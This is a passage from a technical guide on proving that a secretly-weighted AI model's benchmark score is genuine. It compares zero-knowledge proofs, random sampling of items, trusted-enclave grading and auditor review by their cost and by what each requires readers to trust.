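All the complete proofs of inference except Song's require an integer version of the model. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits under ZK-LLM*, estimated how long it would take to prove floating-point arithmetic exactly. Proving the main matrix multiplications for one token in one of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 blocks would take 33.9 hours, compared with 95 seconds for integers. All 48 blocks would take about 67 days.

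If the weights are secret, the developer also has to check how many proofs one commitment can support. A FlashProve commitment supports up to 688,127 batches, enough for more than 32,000 tests of this size. Sable would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs, or 40 tests.

### Prove a random sample

The developer can save most of the proving time by letting the verifier choose which items to check:

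1. The developer runs the whole test and commits to all 500 replies and all 500 marks.
2. A short proof establishes that the committed marks add up to the published total.
3. The auditor reveals a random number that determines the sample.
4. The developer proves inference and grading for the sampled items only.
5. The verifier rejects the entire result if any of these proofs is missing or contradicts a committed mark.

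The random number has to stay secret until the developer has committed to the replies and marks. The number a from the seed rule is unsuitable because the developer has already used it to generate the replies, so it could work out which items will be sampled and falsify only the others. The auditor needs to commit to a second secret number at the start and reveal it in step 3. Wang gives the same warning about checking only some of a model's layers.

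Deriving the sample from a hash of the developer's commitments would avoid the need for an auditor, but the developer could then keep changing a random value in a commitment until the sample missed every false mark. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts and aims for a final error of 2⁻⁴⁰. If 5% of the marks were false, detecting this with that much certainty would take about 1,400 checks, more than the number of items in the test.

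If a share f of the marks is false and the verifier checks k random items, the probability of finding at least one false mark is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

For f = 5% and k = 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. The formula allows the same item to be drawn twice, and if the 59 items drawn from the 500 are all different, the probability rises to 96%. Proving the sample takes three FlashProve batches and 11 minutes instead of 78, though committing to the weights still takes 39 minutes.

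| False marks out of 500 | Chance that 59 different items include one | Different items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 475 |
| 5 | 47% | 225 |
| 25 | 96% | 56 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 28 |

A sample can therefore miss a few false marks, and those few may change the result. Five false passes raise the score from 65.0% to 66.0%, which could put a model ahead of a competitor, and a sample of 59 items misses all five more than half the time. If a safety rule requires that a model solve none of a set of dangerous tasks, one false failure can change the result. The developer should then prove every item, or at least every item in that set.

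The auditor is more likely to catch false marks with the same number of checks by sampling from the marks that a dishonest developer would want to fake. Suppose the developer adds 25 false passes to the true total of 325. A sample of 59 of the 350 claimed passes would include a false one 99% of the time. For a dangerous-capability test, the auditor should sample the claimed failures instead. Either way, the developer has to reveal which items passed, at least to the auditor.

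Repeated tests also make cheating easier to catch. A developer who falsifies one mark in each of ten tests has a 72% chance of being caught at least once. Sampling works best when the same developer faces many audits and being caught once would bring a heavy penalty.

Some systems also sample within each inference. In Anchuri and colleagues' protocol, the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then opens the values along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Opening the path reveals some of the model's weights, which is a problem if they are secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of layers instead, and its largest test was a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters.

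Sampling both items and layers weakens the check. If a proof with sampled layers detects a false reply only half the time, the chance of catching a 5% share of false replies with 59 sampled items falls from 95% to 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)⁵⁹, or 78%. Sampling only the items and proving each chosen item completely is safer.

### Run the grader in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't normally read it. It shows an outsider which code it ran through remote attestation:

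1. The processor hashes the code and settings it has loaded.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the hash and the number with a key built into the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with the published one.

The enclave then signs its results with a key tied to that statement. For the 500-item test, the hash would cover the grading program, which would check the tests and replies against C_K and C_Y before marking anything.

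Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost by running 500 prompts per benchmark through a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only 10% but more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the difference between this setup and the GPU came from running a language model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times the normal cost on a GPU that supports enclaves, but they did not test one.

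Test suites usually run on ordinary processors, so only the smaller overhead applies to them. A repository's tests that normally take 10 minutes would take about 11 minutes in an enclave at the same slowdown, while a zkVM proof on one GPU would take 26 hours. An enclave can also hold the model and its tools together, which suits interactive tasks. By contrast, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs for language models cover only the model's own computation.

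*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes the same approach for a confidential judge. Its enclave signs a record containing hashes of the original grant proposal, the cleaned-up text, the model and the rubric, along with the judge's output and a timestamp. An append-only public log makes later changes visible. The paper reports no measured overhead and recommends measuring it on the actual system. It also recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that controlled the list could approve its own changes.

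Readers of an attested score have to trust the manufacturer's signing keys, the chip's firmware and the isolation of its memory. Researchers have broken each of these protections on some chips. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or power use. Others make two memory addresses refer to the same location, or place a cheap device between the processor and its memory. An attacker who extracts a signing key can produce a valid statement for a grader that never ran. Chipmakers often exclude such attacks from their guarantees. For example, noze notes that the attestation of Nvidia's H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks.

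Physical access matters here because the developer may own the machine and want a particular score. It is better to put the enclave in a data centre that neither the developer nor the auditor controls. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the evaluation on chips from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to break all of the chips to fake matching results, but breaking any one would be enough to steal the weights or the tests.

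### Show the replies to an auditor

The developer can also give all the replies, not just the free text, to the auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The developer opens the commitments C_Y so that the auditor can confirm that these are the replies in the inference proofs. The auditor then grades them and publishes a signed total.

This replaces the proof of grading but not the proof of inference. Without the inference proof, the developer could hand over replies from a better model or from a person.

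The auditor can run the regular expression and the unit tests on an ordinary computer in minutes. Reading the answers would take about nine and a half hours, at five minutes for each free-text answer and 20 seconds for each short one, and would cost roughly $950 at an assumed $100 per hour. That is much more than the computing cost of a proof, but it requires no new software. The auditor will also notice correct answers that the rule rejected.

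Outsiders must trust the auditor's honesty and competence, and the developer must trust the auditor to keep the replies private. A second auditor who marks the replies independently makes the total more credible but doubles the number of people who could leak the replies. The developer can limit what could leak by disclosing only a random sample of 59 replies. The commitments and detection probabilities are the same as for proofs.

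### Choose a design

The developer can choose the method for inference separately from the method for grading. Someone who wants to falsify the score then needs to defeat only the weaker of the two.

| Inference | Grading | What readers trust | What can go wrong if that trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Enclave | Cryptography for the replies, the chip's manufacturer for the marks | False marks or leaked tests and replies, but the weights stay secret |
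| Enclave | zkVM proof | The manufacturer for the replies, cryptography for the marks | Invented replies or leaked weights |
| Proof | Auditor | Cryptography for the replies, the auditor for the marks | False marks or leaked replies |
| Enclave | Enclave, with proofs for a random sample | The manufacturer, with an independent check on large errors | A few false marks, or leaked weights, tests and replies |

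Proved inference with enclave grading is probably the most useful mixture for secret weights. It keeps the weights, the developer's most valuable asset, out of the enclave and lets the auditor use normal test software. In the last design, the enclave has to run the same integer version of the model that the proofs use, because the original model could give different replies.

The table below gives a starting point for each kind of test. "Short" means the question and reply fit into FlashProve's 1,024 tokens. Sable can replace FlashProve for replies of up to 16,384 tokens from a model of about 32 billion parameters if the auditor alone receives the proofs and the number of proofs stays well below the limit.

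| Output | Secret, besides the weights | Model and replies | Stakes | Suggested design | What readers trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Nothing | Up to 400 billion parameters, short | Any | Prove inference, publish the replies and key | Cryptography |
| Short answers | Key or replies | Up to 400 billion, short | Any | Prove inference and grading for every item | Cryptography and the grader's circuit |
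| Single functions or formal proofs | Tests, theorems or replies | Up to 400 billion, short | High | Prove every item, with grading in a zkVM | Cryptography and the guest program |
| Single functions or formal proofs | Tests, theorems or replies | Up to 400 billion, short | Low | Prove a random sample of 59 items | The same, and luck with small errors |
| Free text | Replies, except from the auditor | Up to 400 billion, short | High | Prove inference; the auditor runs the judge and reads a sample | The auditor for the marks |
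| Free text | Replies, even from the auditor | Up to 400 billion, short | High | Prove inference and run the judge in an enclave | The chip's manufacturer for the marks |
| Whole repositories | Tests or replies | Any size the enclave can hold, long and interactive | Any | Run the model, tools and tests in an enclave at a neutral site | The manufacturer and the site's operator |
| Any | Tests or replies | Too large or too long for current proofs | High | Run the model in an enclave; an auditor regrades every reply | The manufacturer for the replies, the auditor for the marks |
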